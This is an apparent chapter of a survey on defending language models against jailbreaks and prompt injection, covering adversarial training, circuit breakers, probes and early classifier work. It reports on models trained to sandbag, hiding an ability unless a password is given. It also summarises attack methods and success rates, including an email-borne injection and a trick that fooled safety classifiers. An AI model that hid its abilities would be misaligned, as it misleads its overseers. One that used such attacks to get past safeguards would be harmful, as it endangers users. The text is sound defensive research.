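The min-max form used in adversarial training is older than the attacks it defends against. Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose papers on the subject date from 1939 onward, and other fields had used robust optimization for decades.

Attacks did motivate applying the min-max form to neural networks. Mądry and colleagues complain that it was unclear what earlier defenses could withstand, and they cite papers that had already broken some of them. Their multi-step search was also an existing attack. Two earlier groups had already used the min-max form for neural networks, but with one-step attacks for the inner search. Mądry and colleagues added a stronger search and evidence that it was good enough.

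Still, this defense was more than a repair with a theory added later. Madry and colleagues stated which attacks the network should resist and conjectured that gradient-based attacks as a class would do no better than their own. Athalye and colleagues then tested the network independently, and the conjecture held. Few defenses in this field are supported by a successful prediction of that kind.

### From human red teams to R2D2

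Adversarial training of chatbots began without a set S. Developers collected harmful conversations and used them to fine-tune their models, that is, to train finished models further on a smaller, specialized dataset. Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 study of red-teaming is an early example. Meta put its Llama 2 chat models through several rounds of manual red-teaming and training. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had language models write the attacks instead. Some of their methods required training a separate attacker for each harmful behavior, which made them expensive to use on a large scale.

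*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which tested 33 models with 18 attack methods, shows how closely a model's strengths can follow its training. Jailbreaks written by people succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat 0.8% of the time, compared with 32.5% for GCG, an automated suffix search. Other differences between the attacks may explain part of this gap, but one would expect such a gap in a model trained against human attackers.

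Mazeika and colleagues also built a defense called R2D2, which applied the image researchers' loop to language models, using GCG as the attack. GCG was too slow to use directly, taking 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model of this size, so they borrowed a shortcut from image research and kept a pool of 180 attacks that they improved a little at a time. In each round, the program picked eight attacks from the pool, ran five steps of GCG on them against the current model, and updated the model. One part of the training objective lowered the probability of the harmful answer, another raised the probability of a fixed refusal, and a third preserved the model's ability to hold ordinary conversations. Every 50 rounds, the program replaced a fifth of the pool with fresh starting points. Training took 500 rounds and 16 hours on eight processors.

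This amounts to an automated attack-and-patch cycle. It worked well against the attack used in training but much less well against others. Zou and colleagues compared R2D2 with a refusal-trained model, both built on Mistral 7B. GCG attacks succeeded 88.7% of the time against the refusal-trained model and 7.8% of the time against R2D2. PAIR, which uses readable prompts, succeeded 69.5% and 59.9% of the time, respectively. R2D2 also scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality scored out of ten, with 6.00 compared with 7.60 for the other model.

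These are two different fine-tuned models, so the gaps do not measure the effect of R2D2 alone. Mazeika and colleagues' own comparison comes closer to isolating that effect, because they compared R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, which shares its base model and much of its training recipe.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
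| TAP, a branching relative of PAIR | 66.5% | 60.8% |

The large drop for human jailbreaks shows that some of the protection did spread. The size of the fall in quality, from 7.60 to 6.00, is uncertain because Mazeika and colleagues scored what appears to be the same refusal-trained model at only 6.5. They concluded that developers may have to train against several different attacks to get protection that generalizes. Anthropic also later reported that fine-tuning on attacks generalized poorly.

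### Attacking representations instead of text

Searching through text is slow because words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change a word slightly and follow a gradient, as they can with a pixel. Gradient methods do work on a model's representations of the text, which consist of numbers. Latent adversarial training therefore alters these representations rather than the prompt.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a targeted form of the method. They paired each harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal. Using projected gradient descent, they searched for small changes to the model's representations, at four layers spread through the network, that made the harmful answer more likely. They then trained the model to refuse despite those changes. They reasoned that representations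 capture more abstract features than words do, so one change to them might stand in for many prompts.

They combined this with similar attacks on the model's input layer and tested the combined method on Llama-3-8B. PAIR attacks succeeded 8.9% of the time against the original model, 14.3% after refusal training alone and 3.3% after the combined method. When the attacker supplied the opening of the answer, the rates were 48.8%, 13.5% and 6.8%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. In a parallel experiment on Llama 2, the combined method needed less than one seven-hundredth as many training passes as R2D2.

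Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, later ran five attacks on the Llama-3-8B model trained with latent adversarial training. GCG succeeded on 9% of the harmful requests and PAIR on 15%. But an attack that uses another language model to write natural-looking prompts to fit a given harmful answer succeeded on 94%.

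### Google DeepMind's hardening of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of adversarial training in a major commercial model. It describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection. In the main scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarize some emails, one of which contains a hidden order to send private information to the attacker. The user is the victim here and would be the attacker in a case of misuse, but the training methods are much the same.

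Google DeepMind continuously ran a set of automated attacks against successive versions of Gemini. To build training data, the team generated a wide range of conversations in which Gemini used tools such as email. It then ran the attacks on Gemini and kept thousands of injected instructions that worked. For each one, it produced a response in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. The team fine-tuned the model on these pairs and added reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. It kept the calendar tool out of the training data to see whether the protection would extend to a new setting.

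| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from about 89% to 42%. Beam Search, which produces strings of random-looking tokens, almost stopped working, while TAP, which writes ordinary language, still succeeded nearly every time in the calendar setting. R2D2 showed the same split. The two versions of Gemini also differ in many ways besides this training, so the training may not account for the whole change.

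Shi and colleagues also reused 1,799 prompts containing attacks that they had prepared against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They admit that without adaptive attacks they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's security. Gemini 2.5 did not show the quality penalty seen with R2D2, and it performed about as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard. Adding a written warning to its prompt cut TAP's success rate in the calendar setting from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had held TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this setting the warning reduced TAP's success more than the training did.

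Training and testing used the same attack algorithms, though with different tools and conversations. Shi and colleagues accept that nobody can list all possible attacks, and they describe the protection against unknown attacks as "unquantifiable".

### Whether adversarial training now generalizes better

Work since 2025 has mostly tried to widen the range of attacks used in training. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combined attacks on text with attacks on the numbers inside the model, and reported better generalization than from either alone. But in Hu and colleagues' test, at least one of the five attacks broke the resulting Llama-3-8B model on 77% of requests.

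Hu and colleagues offer an explanation for such failures. Adversarial training can fail because it doesn't find the worst change to a given prompt, or because it starts from too few kinds of prompt. Researchers had worked hard on the first problem and neglected the second, which would explain why a model can withstand an optimized suffix but comply with a request in the past tense. They therefore used a second language model to generate many natural prompts that would plausibly lead to a given harmful answer, and ran adversarial training on those. They also prove that the resulting error is at most 2Mε, where M is a limit on the size of the loss and ε now measures how far the generated prompts differ from natural ones. The proof assumes a value for ε, and the bound isn't useful because nobody knows the real one.

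The method reduced the share of requests broken by at least one attack to 36% on Llama-3-8B and 18% on Qwen2.5-14B. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated prompts per harmful behavior from 1 to 16, the success rate of the strongest attack fell from 54% to 22%, as their explanation predicts. But that attack is also the technique they used to generate the training prompts. GCG succeeded slightly more often against the new method (8%) than against the plain adversarial training it builds on (4%). The trained Llama model also answered only 46% of the prompts in a test for excessive caution, down from 66% before training. Models trained with the older methods scored about as low.

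*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning without showing it any known jailbreaks, then trained a defender, based on Llama-3.1-8B, on the attacks it discovered. On five attack methods that the defender had never seen, an average score for harmful detail fell by 43.2%. An otherwise identical defender trained on one fixed family of attacks did not generalize in this way. This comparison is the best evidence here that variety in training attacks matters. However, the improvement against PAIR was only 20% to 28%, and one translation attack became more effective. The defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but its MT-Bench score dropped from 7.42 to 5.50, a larger loss than R2D2's.

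Letting an attacker and a defender train against each other brings problems of its own. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, describe two. The attacker settles on a few tricks that work, and the defender forgets how to handle older ones. They measure the attacker's variety on a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, using

H(p) / log 120

where H(p) is the entropy of the attacker's choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. An attacker that uses all 120 cells equally scores 1, and one that uses only six scores about 0.37. Yu and colleagues reward the attacker for reaching neglected cells and keep a store of old attacks for the defender to practice on. They report better resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Their grid is a sensible device, but somebody had to draw it from attack styles already known, and a new style would have no cell.

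Training on jailbreaks may not always be necessary. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that adjusts selected internal parts of a model, so it is not adversarial training in the usual sense. A version trained on plain harmful requests rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, and a version also trained on two families of jailbreaks rejected 96.6%.

Attackers are using the same kind of training. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacker model trained for prompt injection against GPT-5.6 Terra also succeeded against six other models, including one with a defense designed to resist adaptive attacks.

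Adversarial training generalizes better than it did in 2024, but most of the evidence comes from small open models, and the gains are smallest where the test attack differs most from the training attacks.

### What remained of the theory

Mądry and colleagues' guarantee depends on S, the set of changes an attacker may make. Since a jailbreak can be any text, the inner problem would be to find the most effective prompt anyone could ever write, and no search comes close to that. With images, repeated searches all ended at about the same loss, so a developer could reasonably believe that there was no much worse change to find. That evidence is missing for language models, where different searches give very different results, as they did against latent adversarial training. A model's resistance to one good attack is therefore little evidence that it will resist the next.

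Researchers kept the formula but changed what S means. Sheshadri and colleagues limited how far their attack could move the representations, but they chose the limit by trying several values, and it does not correspond to any known set of prompts. Hu and colleagues removed the limit and controlled the attack only by its number of steps. In both cases S is a setting chosen to make training work well and no longer describes an attacker.

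The theory's practical advice held up better. It implies that training against a weak attack produces a weak defense, and experiments on images have repeatedly confirmed this. Hu and colleagues' distinction between search and coverage also comes from the min-max formula, and it gave them a testable prediction. But developers cannot use the formula to decide which attacks to cover. R2D2 relied on an attack that other researchers had already found, and Google DeepMind relied on a collection of attacks that its team kept running against each new model.

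## Circuit breakers and the idea of acting on internal representations

Zou and colleagues wanted circuit breakers to end this dependence on known attacks. When they published the method in June 2024, they described it as a move away from "the traditional cat-and-mouse paradigm", nearly the same words Cohen and colleagues had used about image certificates five years earlier. Unlike Cohen and colleagues, they had no proof, so they based their confidence on research into the internals of language models, which had begun for other reasons.

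### Reading and controlling representations

That research is called representation engineering, and several of the same people started it. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) took their approach from neuroscience, where one school explains thought by the connections between individual neurons and another by patterns of activity across large populations of them. Most researchers trying to understand the inner workings of neural networks were following the first school, but Zou and colleagues followed the second and looked for patterns in a model's representations that correspond to whole concepts, such as honesty or harmfulness.

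A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the work into reading representations and controlling them. To read a concept, a researcher gives the model pairs of prompts that differ mainly in that concept and compares the representations. Suppose each representation has only two numbers. Prompts that ask for an honest answer give about (5, 2), and prompts that ask for a lie give about (1, 2). The difference, called a direction, is (4, 0), so the first number carries the information about honesty, and the researcher can watch it while the model answers other questions. To control the concept, the researcher adds some multiple of (4, 0) to the representations as the model runs. Real representations have thousands of numbers, but 5 to 128 examples are usually enough to find a useful direction.

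Three Llama 2 chat models chose the right answer 32% of the time on average on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues picked the right answer 57% to 61% of the time by using directions they found in the same models' representations, so the representations held information that the models' answers did not reveal. They cautioned that a successful reading shows only a correlation. To show that a representation affects behavior, a researcher has to change the representation and check whether the behavior changes.

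Changing representations during every conversation takes extra computation, so the 2023 paper also introduced a way to build the change into the model. The developer adds small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, and trains them until the model's representations match a chosen target, leaving the original weights unchanged. Circuit breakers later reused this procedure with a different target. The 2023 paper had already proposed resisting jailbreaks as one of many uses, along with detecting lies and editing facts.

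### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

The next step had more to do with attacks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak can reach it. Removing that knowledge, which researchers call unlearning, would leave even a jailbroken model with nothing useful to reveal. Li and colleagues named their method CUT, but most people now know it as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), as *Exploration Hacking* (2026) notes.

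They started with a direction that was supposed to stand for ignorance. They took the model's representation of a sentence telling it that it was a novice at some dangerous subject, and subtracted its representation of a sentence telling it that it was an expert. They then trained the model on hazardous texts, mostly biology papers and cybersecurity documents, to minimize

‖new(x) − (old(x) + c·h)‖²

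Here h is the direction of ignorance, and c sets how far to push representations along it. The terms old(x) and new(x) are the representations of text x in the original model and in the model being trained. A second term penalized any change in the representations of harmless text.

Zephyr 7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biological weapons and related topics fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, the model lost much of its knowledge of ordinary virology and computer security, which a doctor or a network administrator might need.

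Li and colleagues also tried the automated attack GCG on a larger model, Yi-34B, using one question from each of two subjects. GCG extracted the correct answers from the original model within 50 steps, but the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps. Two questions are weak evidence of robustness, and *The Attacker Moves Second* later counted unlearning among the areas where attackers keep breaking published defenses.

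The version of RMU that Zou and colleagues built on pushed the representations of hazardous text toward a fixed random direction and no longer used the contrast between novice and expert. Disrupting the representations was apparently enough, so the original explanation, that the model was learning to resemble a novice, seems to have been unnecessary. This was hard to check by inspecting the trained model because, as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out, the changes RMU makes to a model's weights are not interpretable.

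### How representation rerouting works

RMU tries to remove knowledge of a subject, whereas circuit breakers target harmful answers on any subject. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model writes its answer in many steps and an attacker must keep control throughout, so the defender has many chances to intervene. They also argued that a developer needs a good set of examples of harmful output, not a list of possible attacks. Kim and colleagues had made a similar point with the word "purple", although Zou and colleagues cite that paper among the filtering defenses that a skilled attacker can still get around.

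The argument depends on Zou and colleagues' assertion that the representation behind a harmful answer is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". If that is true, disrupting the representation once will stop every attack. The assertion is about how particular networks behave, so only experiments can test it.

Their main technique, representation rerouting, uses two datasets, a circuit breaker set of harmful text and a retain set of text that the model should keep handling as before. The retain set includes ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama-3, which already had thorough refusal training, they added examples of refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep its ability to refuse.

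For a piece of harmful text, let a be its representation in the original model and b its representation in the model under training. The rerouting loss is

Lₛ = ReLU( a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) )

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between a and b. It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

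Suppose a is (3, 4) and, early in training, b is (4, 3). Both have length 5, and a·b = 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The loss is also 0.96, because b still points almost the same way as a. Further training turns b to (−4, 3). Now a·b = −12 + 12 = 0 and the loss is zero. If b turned all the way to (−3, −4), the cosine would be −1, but ReLU would keep the loss at zero, so turning b past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss any further.

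This loss does not depend on a representation's length, so (−40, 30) gives the same loss as (−4, 3). Zou and colleagues found that the representations of harmful text often became much longer after training, although they had done nothing to encourage this.

For harmless text, the retain loss is simply the distance between the two representations:

Lᵣ = ‖a − b‖

If a is (1, 2) and b has drifted to (1.3, 2.4), the loss is 0.5. The training program minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, and the weights change as it goes:

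L = α(1 − t/2T) Lₛ + α(t/2T) Lᵣ

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. Zou and colleagues used α = 10 and 150 steps for Llama-3. The rerouting loss starts with a weight of almost 10 and the retain loss with almost none. At step 75 the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Training begins by disrupting harmful representations and gives increasing weight to limiting the damage to everything else. With the example vectors, the total at step 75 is 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.45, and turning b from (4, 3) to (−4, 3) reduces it to 1.25.

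The procedure took 20 minutes on one processor, compared with 16 hours on eight for R2D2. A model with circuit breakers keeps its refusal training, so it still declines most harmful requests. If an attack gets past the refusal, the model typically begins a harmful answer, then switches to meaningless text before revealing anything useful.

### What the first tests found

Zou and colleagues tested two models on HarmBench under ten conditions, including a plain harmful request with no attack. The table gives attack success rates for some of these conditions.

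| Condition | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, rerouted | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Attacker supplies the opening of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

R2D2 averaged 31.7%, although it did slightly better than the rerouted Mistral against GCG, the attack used in R2D2's training. Rerouting reduced the models' abilities only slightly. On the conversation test MT-Bench, Mistral's score fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama-3's from 8.05 to 8.00.

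The increase in false refusals was a bigger drawback. On 500 harmless requests from real users, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% and Llama-3's from 2.2% to 6.2%. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model, refused 20.6% of the same requests, so 6.2% looked acceptable in 2024, but it would be a lot for a service with millions of users.

The method also worked outside ordinary chat. To attack a model that accepts images, Zou and colleagues used projected gradient descent, the search that Mądry and colleagues had used. Rerouting reduced the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 91.0% to 14.3%. In another test, they gave a model tools, such as one for sending email, and forced it to begin its reply with a call to one of them. Rerouting reduced its compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14%.

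Ablations, which test variations of the method, show how much of the design came from trial and error. When Zou and colleagues trained Llama-3 with RMU's loss, the training failed to converge. On Mistral it converged and gave stronger protection than rerouting, with an average success rate over six attacks of 2.8% compared with 7.0%, but the model's MT-Bench score was also lower, at 7.1 compared with 7.5. Pushing Llama-3's representations toward a new random direction at every step worked with one kind of random vector and failed with another. No theory had singled out the cosine loss, and the researchers chose it because it was stable and gave the best balance of safety and ability.

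Another ablation bears on the claim that circuit breakers do not depend on the attack. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful examples into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each, and tested each one on all six. Protection was strongest in the category a model had trained on, and elsewhere it depended largely on how close the training examples were to the harms in the test. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of training category. Rerouting may therefore spare developers from listing attacks, but they still have to list harms, and an omission can leave a gap in protection.

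Zou and colleagues call the attacks in their tests "unseen" because they were absent from the training data. But the team used stored attack cases from HarmBench, the benchmark behind their main results, to help choose their settings. Those settings may therefore have suited some of the test attacks better than new kinds of attack. Nobody had adapted the stored cases to circuit breakers.

### Harmfulness probes

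Zou and colleagues also tested a simpler idea that attracted less attention at the time. They left the model unchanged and trained "harmfulness probes" to distinguish the representations of the circuit breaker set from those of the retain set. The probe checks every token of the answer, and if it flags one, the program cuts the answer off and shows a refusal.

The simplest probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of 0.5 and 0.25, the representation (3, 4) scores 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and (1, 2) scores 1. If the threshold is 2, the probe flags the first and passes the second. A slightly larger probe, a neural network with two small hidden layers, can also learn patterns that a weighted sum would miss.

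The threshold must be set carefully, because one flagged token is enough to stop an answer. If a probe wrongly flagged one harmless token in 10,000, and these errors were independent, it would cut off about 5% of harmless 500-token answers. Errors on neighboring tokens probably occur together, which would lower the figure, but a probe with a very low error rate per token can still annoy many users.

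For a fair comparison, Zou and colleagues set the thresholds so that the probes refused about as many harmless requests as the rerouted models did. The table gives the average attack success rate over five conditions.

| Safeguard | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Weighted-sum probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Neural-network probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

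Rerouting did better than the probes on average, but on Mistral the neural-network probe did better against jailbreaks written by people (5.2% compared with 6.8%). Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the test favored the probes in one respect, because the attacker did not know a probe was there and did not try to fool it.

Before circuit breakers existed, researchers had long used probes to study what networks represent. Zou and colleagues showed that a probe applied to the whole answer could perform nearly as well as a method that retrained the model. Anthropic and Google later deployed related probes.

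### What later attacks did to the claim

In July 2024, a month after the paper appeared, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that their attack succeeded 100% of the time against both rerouted models. Zou and colleagues had measured success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% for this type of attack, which requires access to a model's internals. They had included such attacks as a stand-in for the worst case, so the new result undermines the most striking part of their evidence. It does not show that circuit breakers are worse than other defenses, since Schwinn and Geisler got the same 100% on three models without circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler also call the attack unrealistically strong as a test of closed commercial models.

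The second break is harder to dismiss. *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported in October 2025 that an adaptive attack succeeded against circuit breakers on HarmBench 100% of the time. The attack worked through the text of the prompt, which any user controls. The attackers had plenty of computing power, so the result doesn't show how circuit breakers would hold up against casual misuse.

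These breaks count against the premise that a harmful answer always depends on the same representations. Either some prompts lead the model to a harmful answer through representations that the training did not disrupt, or the disruption was less complete than it looked, and the published results do not show which.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studies models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Without rerouting, a fixed edit to a model's representations recovered 99% of the hidden ability. After the researchers added rerouting, the same edit recovered none of it, and even fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth. But the model still had the ability. With the password, it performed almost as well as before, and removing the adapter that did the rerouting returned the model to its ordinary locked state. Zou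 and colleagues had described circuit breakers as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output. It would be more accurate to say that they block access to that ability, and an attacker might find a way around the block.

Later work on representations has also gone back to attack and repair. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) examines a defense that detects jailbreaks from concepts in a model's representations. An adaptive attack consistently broke it. The researchers then studied how the model represented the successful attack prompts, and built a new detector that compares representations across several layers. An attacker who knew every detail of the new detector succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. The new detector has the advantage of needing no jailbreak examples for calibration, but its designers found the signal it relies on by analyzing a successful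 attack.

### Whether circuit breakers were trained on attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* groups circuit breakers with two defenses against prompt injection as methods that train against existing attacks. It describes all three as generating adversarial examples, partly by optimization, and including them in training. Zou and colleagues, however, call their circuit-breaker method "attack-agnostic" and contrast it with adversarial training. The disagreement affects whether circuit breakers should be traced to attack and repair or to a theory of robustness.

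The training data mostly support the inventors' account. Zou and colleagues built the circuit breaker set by having a language model without safety training write short harmful requests, and harmful answers to them, in many categories. They removed any example that closely resembled a HarmBench test request. They don't describe using optimized suffixes, role-play prompts or any other collection of jailbreaks. The harmful examples for the image model were also written requests and answers about ordinary photographs, with no images altered to fool the model.

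Part of the training data comes close to an attack. A model with good refusal training prepares to refuse a harmful request, so the request alone does not produce the representations that the trainer wants to disrupt. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues therefore added text that gets past the refusal. According to their fuller explanation, they deleted the request and kept only the harmful answer, though in one place they call this text "requests that bypass refusal mechanisms", which sounds like a set of jailbreaks. Giving the model only the answer puts it in roughly the state that a successful attack would, particularly an attack that supplies the opening of the answer.

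The addition helped, but the method does not depend on it. Without it, Llama-3's average attack success rate over six attacks was 5.8% instead of 2.5%, still far below the original model's rate. Mistral received no such text, and the success rate of attacks that supply the opening still fell from 95.0% to 4.9%.

So the 2025 classification is wrong about the contents of the training data. *JPU* (2026), a paper on another jailbreak defense, lists circuit breakers as a representation-based defense, which fits better. But the criticism behind the 2025 classification is sound. Like the failed image defenses, rerouting uses a fixed training set, with no search for inputs that would defeat it. This is a weakness whether the set contains jailbreaks or plain harmful answers.

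"Attack-agnostic" therefore fairly describes how Zou and colleagues trained the model, but not the protection it gave. The central idea came from the study of model internals rather than from any particular jailbreak. Attacks influenced the work when the researchers chose settings and compared loss functions, because they judged both by how often attacks succeeded.

### Who has used rerouting

The clearest case of deployment is Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 8B from Gray Swan, a security company where Zou and several of his co-authors worked. Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. In the 2024 paper, the company's own researchers reported that Cygnet had an average attack success rate of 0.8% and scored higher than the original Llama-3 on tests of ability.

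Gray Swan launched Cygnet on July 16, 2024, free on its website and for a fee through an API, and called it an "illustration" of what the company could do for other firms' models. The product page, *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet* (Gray Swan, 2024), also offered it for use on customers' own machines. There the company promised to harden Cygnet as it discovered new threats, which is a cycle of attack and repair even if the original method was not.

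No public evidence shows that any frontier developer has deployed representation rerouting. The closest thing to it is a draft risk framework from February 2025, in which xAI (2025), the developer of Grok, listed circuit breakers among the safeguards it "may potentially utilize" and cited Zou and colleagues' paper. By August, xAI had dropped them from the list, which now consisted of safety training, instructions placed before the user's prompt, and filters on inputs and outputs. The versions from December 2025 and June 2026 (xAI, 2026) contain essentially the same list. A developer could use rerouting without announcing it, but developers have publicly described their filters and probes, and it would be odd for all of them to keep quiet about rerouting alone.

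Ease of repair may explain the preference. When an attack gets past a filter or a probe, the developer can retrain that small part without changing the main model. With rerouting, the developer has to change the main model again and then check that it has not become worse at other tasks.

Gray Swan's business has moved in the same direction. Its *Find AI Failures Before They Find You* advertises an automated attacker called Shade and a monitor called Cygnal, which is supposed to block the weaknesses that Shade finds in testing once a system is in use. The company now tells customers that red-teamers have made more than three million attack attempts, and that these "drive our methods".

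## How the first Constitutional Classifiers were designed

Gray Swan's red-teamers also attacked early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, according to Anthropic's announcement. Unlike rerouting, Anthropic's approach left Claude unchanged and added two other models, one to screen what the user sends and one to screen what Claude writes.

Developers, including Anthropic, were already practicing attack and repair by fine-tuning their models on successful red-team attacks, but the models remained vulnerable to universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues say they turned to classifiers because this fine-tuning did not generalize reliably in their preliminary experiments. A model might learn to refuse in ordinary text, for example, and still comply when the conversation involved computer code. Sharma and colleagues did not publish the experiments, so it is hard to know how bad the failure was,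 or whether a more varied set of attacks would have fixed it.

The first classifiers that outsiders attacked were ordinary language models prompted with written instructions on what to flag. The team says it preferred fine-tuned classifiers because fine-tuning let it fix weaknesses systematically and because a specialized model needs less computation.

By August 2024 the project was far enough along that Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited outsiders to apply to attack a safeguard system the company had not yet deployed. The announcement already named universal jailbreaks as the target, so Anthropic did not choose this narrower goal afterward to fit its results.

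### A trial on one narrow subject

Three of the Anthropic researchers, Mrinank Sharma, Jesse Mu and Ethan Perez, also worked on a smaller study that shows in more detail why prompted classifiers were not enough. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried only to stop a model from helping someone make a bomb, hoping this would be easier than blocking every kind of harm. The paper appeared in December 2024, but the newest model in it dates from May, so much of the work was probably done while Anthropic was developing its prototype.

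Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a failure only if it contained accurate technical detail not already in the prompt, and enough of it for a middle-school student to build a lethal device. People judged the answers. An automatic judge would have been useless for comparing classifiers, because a developer could use the judge as the filter and get a perfect score. The attackers knew the classifiers' written instructions and could see the probabilities the models assigned to likely next tokens, which is more than an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot can see.

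Wang and colleagues say they did not test randomized smoothing or perplexity filters because, in the papers that introduced them, these defenses either did poorly against natural-language attacks or damaged the model's performance too much. So people close to Anthropic's project considered a defense with roots in robustness theory and set it aside because of its measured results. They left circuit breakers for future work.

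They did test adversarial training by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse thousands of jailbreaks generated with HarmBench's attack methods. They trained three versions, each on a different mixture of attacks and harmless requests. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Known jailbreaks | PAIR | Disguised essay request | Optimized suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.4% | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |
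| Trained, 11% attack data | 0% | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Trained, 15% attack data | 0% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| Trained, 16% attack data | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Training stopped the attacks that resembled the training data, but it did much less against a request, found by hand, that looked like a harmless essay topic. The percentages in that column come from only ten answers per model, so the differences among the three trained versions may mean little, but all three failed. Sharma and colleagues reported the same kind of failure in their own experiments in January 2025, without giving numbers.

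Wang and colleagues then tested five existing classifiers. Lowering a classifier's threshold usually catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary requests. To compare the classifiers fairly, they lowered each threshold until the classifier caught every successful jailbreak they had found, then measured the share of ordinary requests it would block. They counted anything over 5% as a defeat. A classifier built on GPT-4o did best, blocking at most 0.24% of ordinary requests when set to catch the known jailbreaks, PAIR and the essay request. But when the attackers got the guarded model to include text in its answer that misled the classifier about what it was supposed to judge, the figure rose to 100%. The same trick also defeated the other four classifiers, which would have blocked at least 30% of ordinary requests.

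Wang and colleagues' own classifier was also a prompted GPT-4o. It read the whole exchange, worked through a checklist, and blocked anything that disturbed the expected format of its reasoning. Volunteers on a public web page made more than 3,000 attempts to get past it and found six attacks that worked, which Wang and colleagues used to revise the instructions. The revised classifier withstood the trick that had beaten the others and blocked only 0.12% of ordinary requests, but it consistently failed on one of the 321 known jailbreaks in the test set. Because it answered only yes or no, it had no threshold to lower. Further changes to the instructions either made it block too many requests or did not make it more robust overall. Wang and colleagues suggested fine-tuning as the remedy, and Sharma and colleagues later drew the same lesson from the study.

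Wang and colleagues borrowed the idea of a factor of safety from engineering, where a bridge has one if it can carry more than its expected load. Their first classifier flagged only complete, clearly dangerous instructions, and it missed answers to the essay request. They then wrote one that flagged individual steps toward a bomb, well before an answer became seriously dangerous, and tuned it on the same 130 or so example transcripts. This second classifier caught the attack that the first had missed. An attack had prompted the change, but a factor of safety is a general principle, and it gave the researchers a reason to expect protection against attacks they had not seen.

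### From a written list to training data

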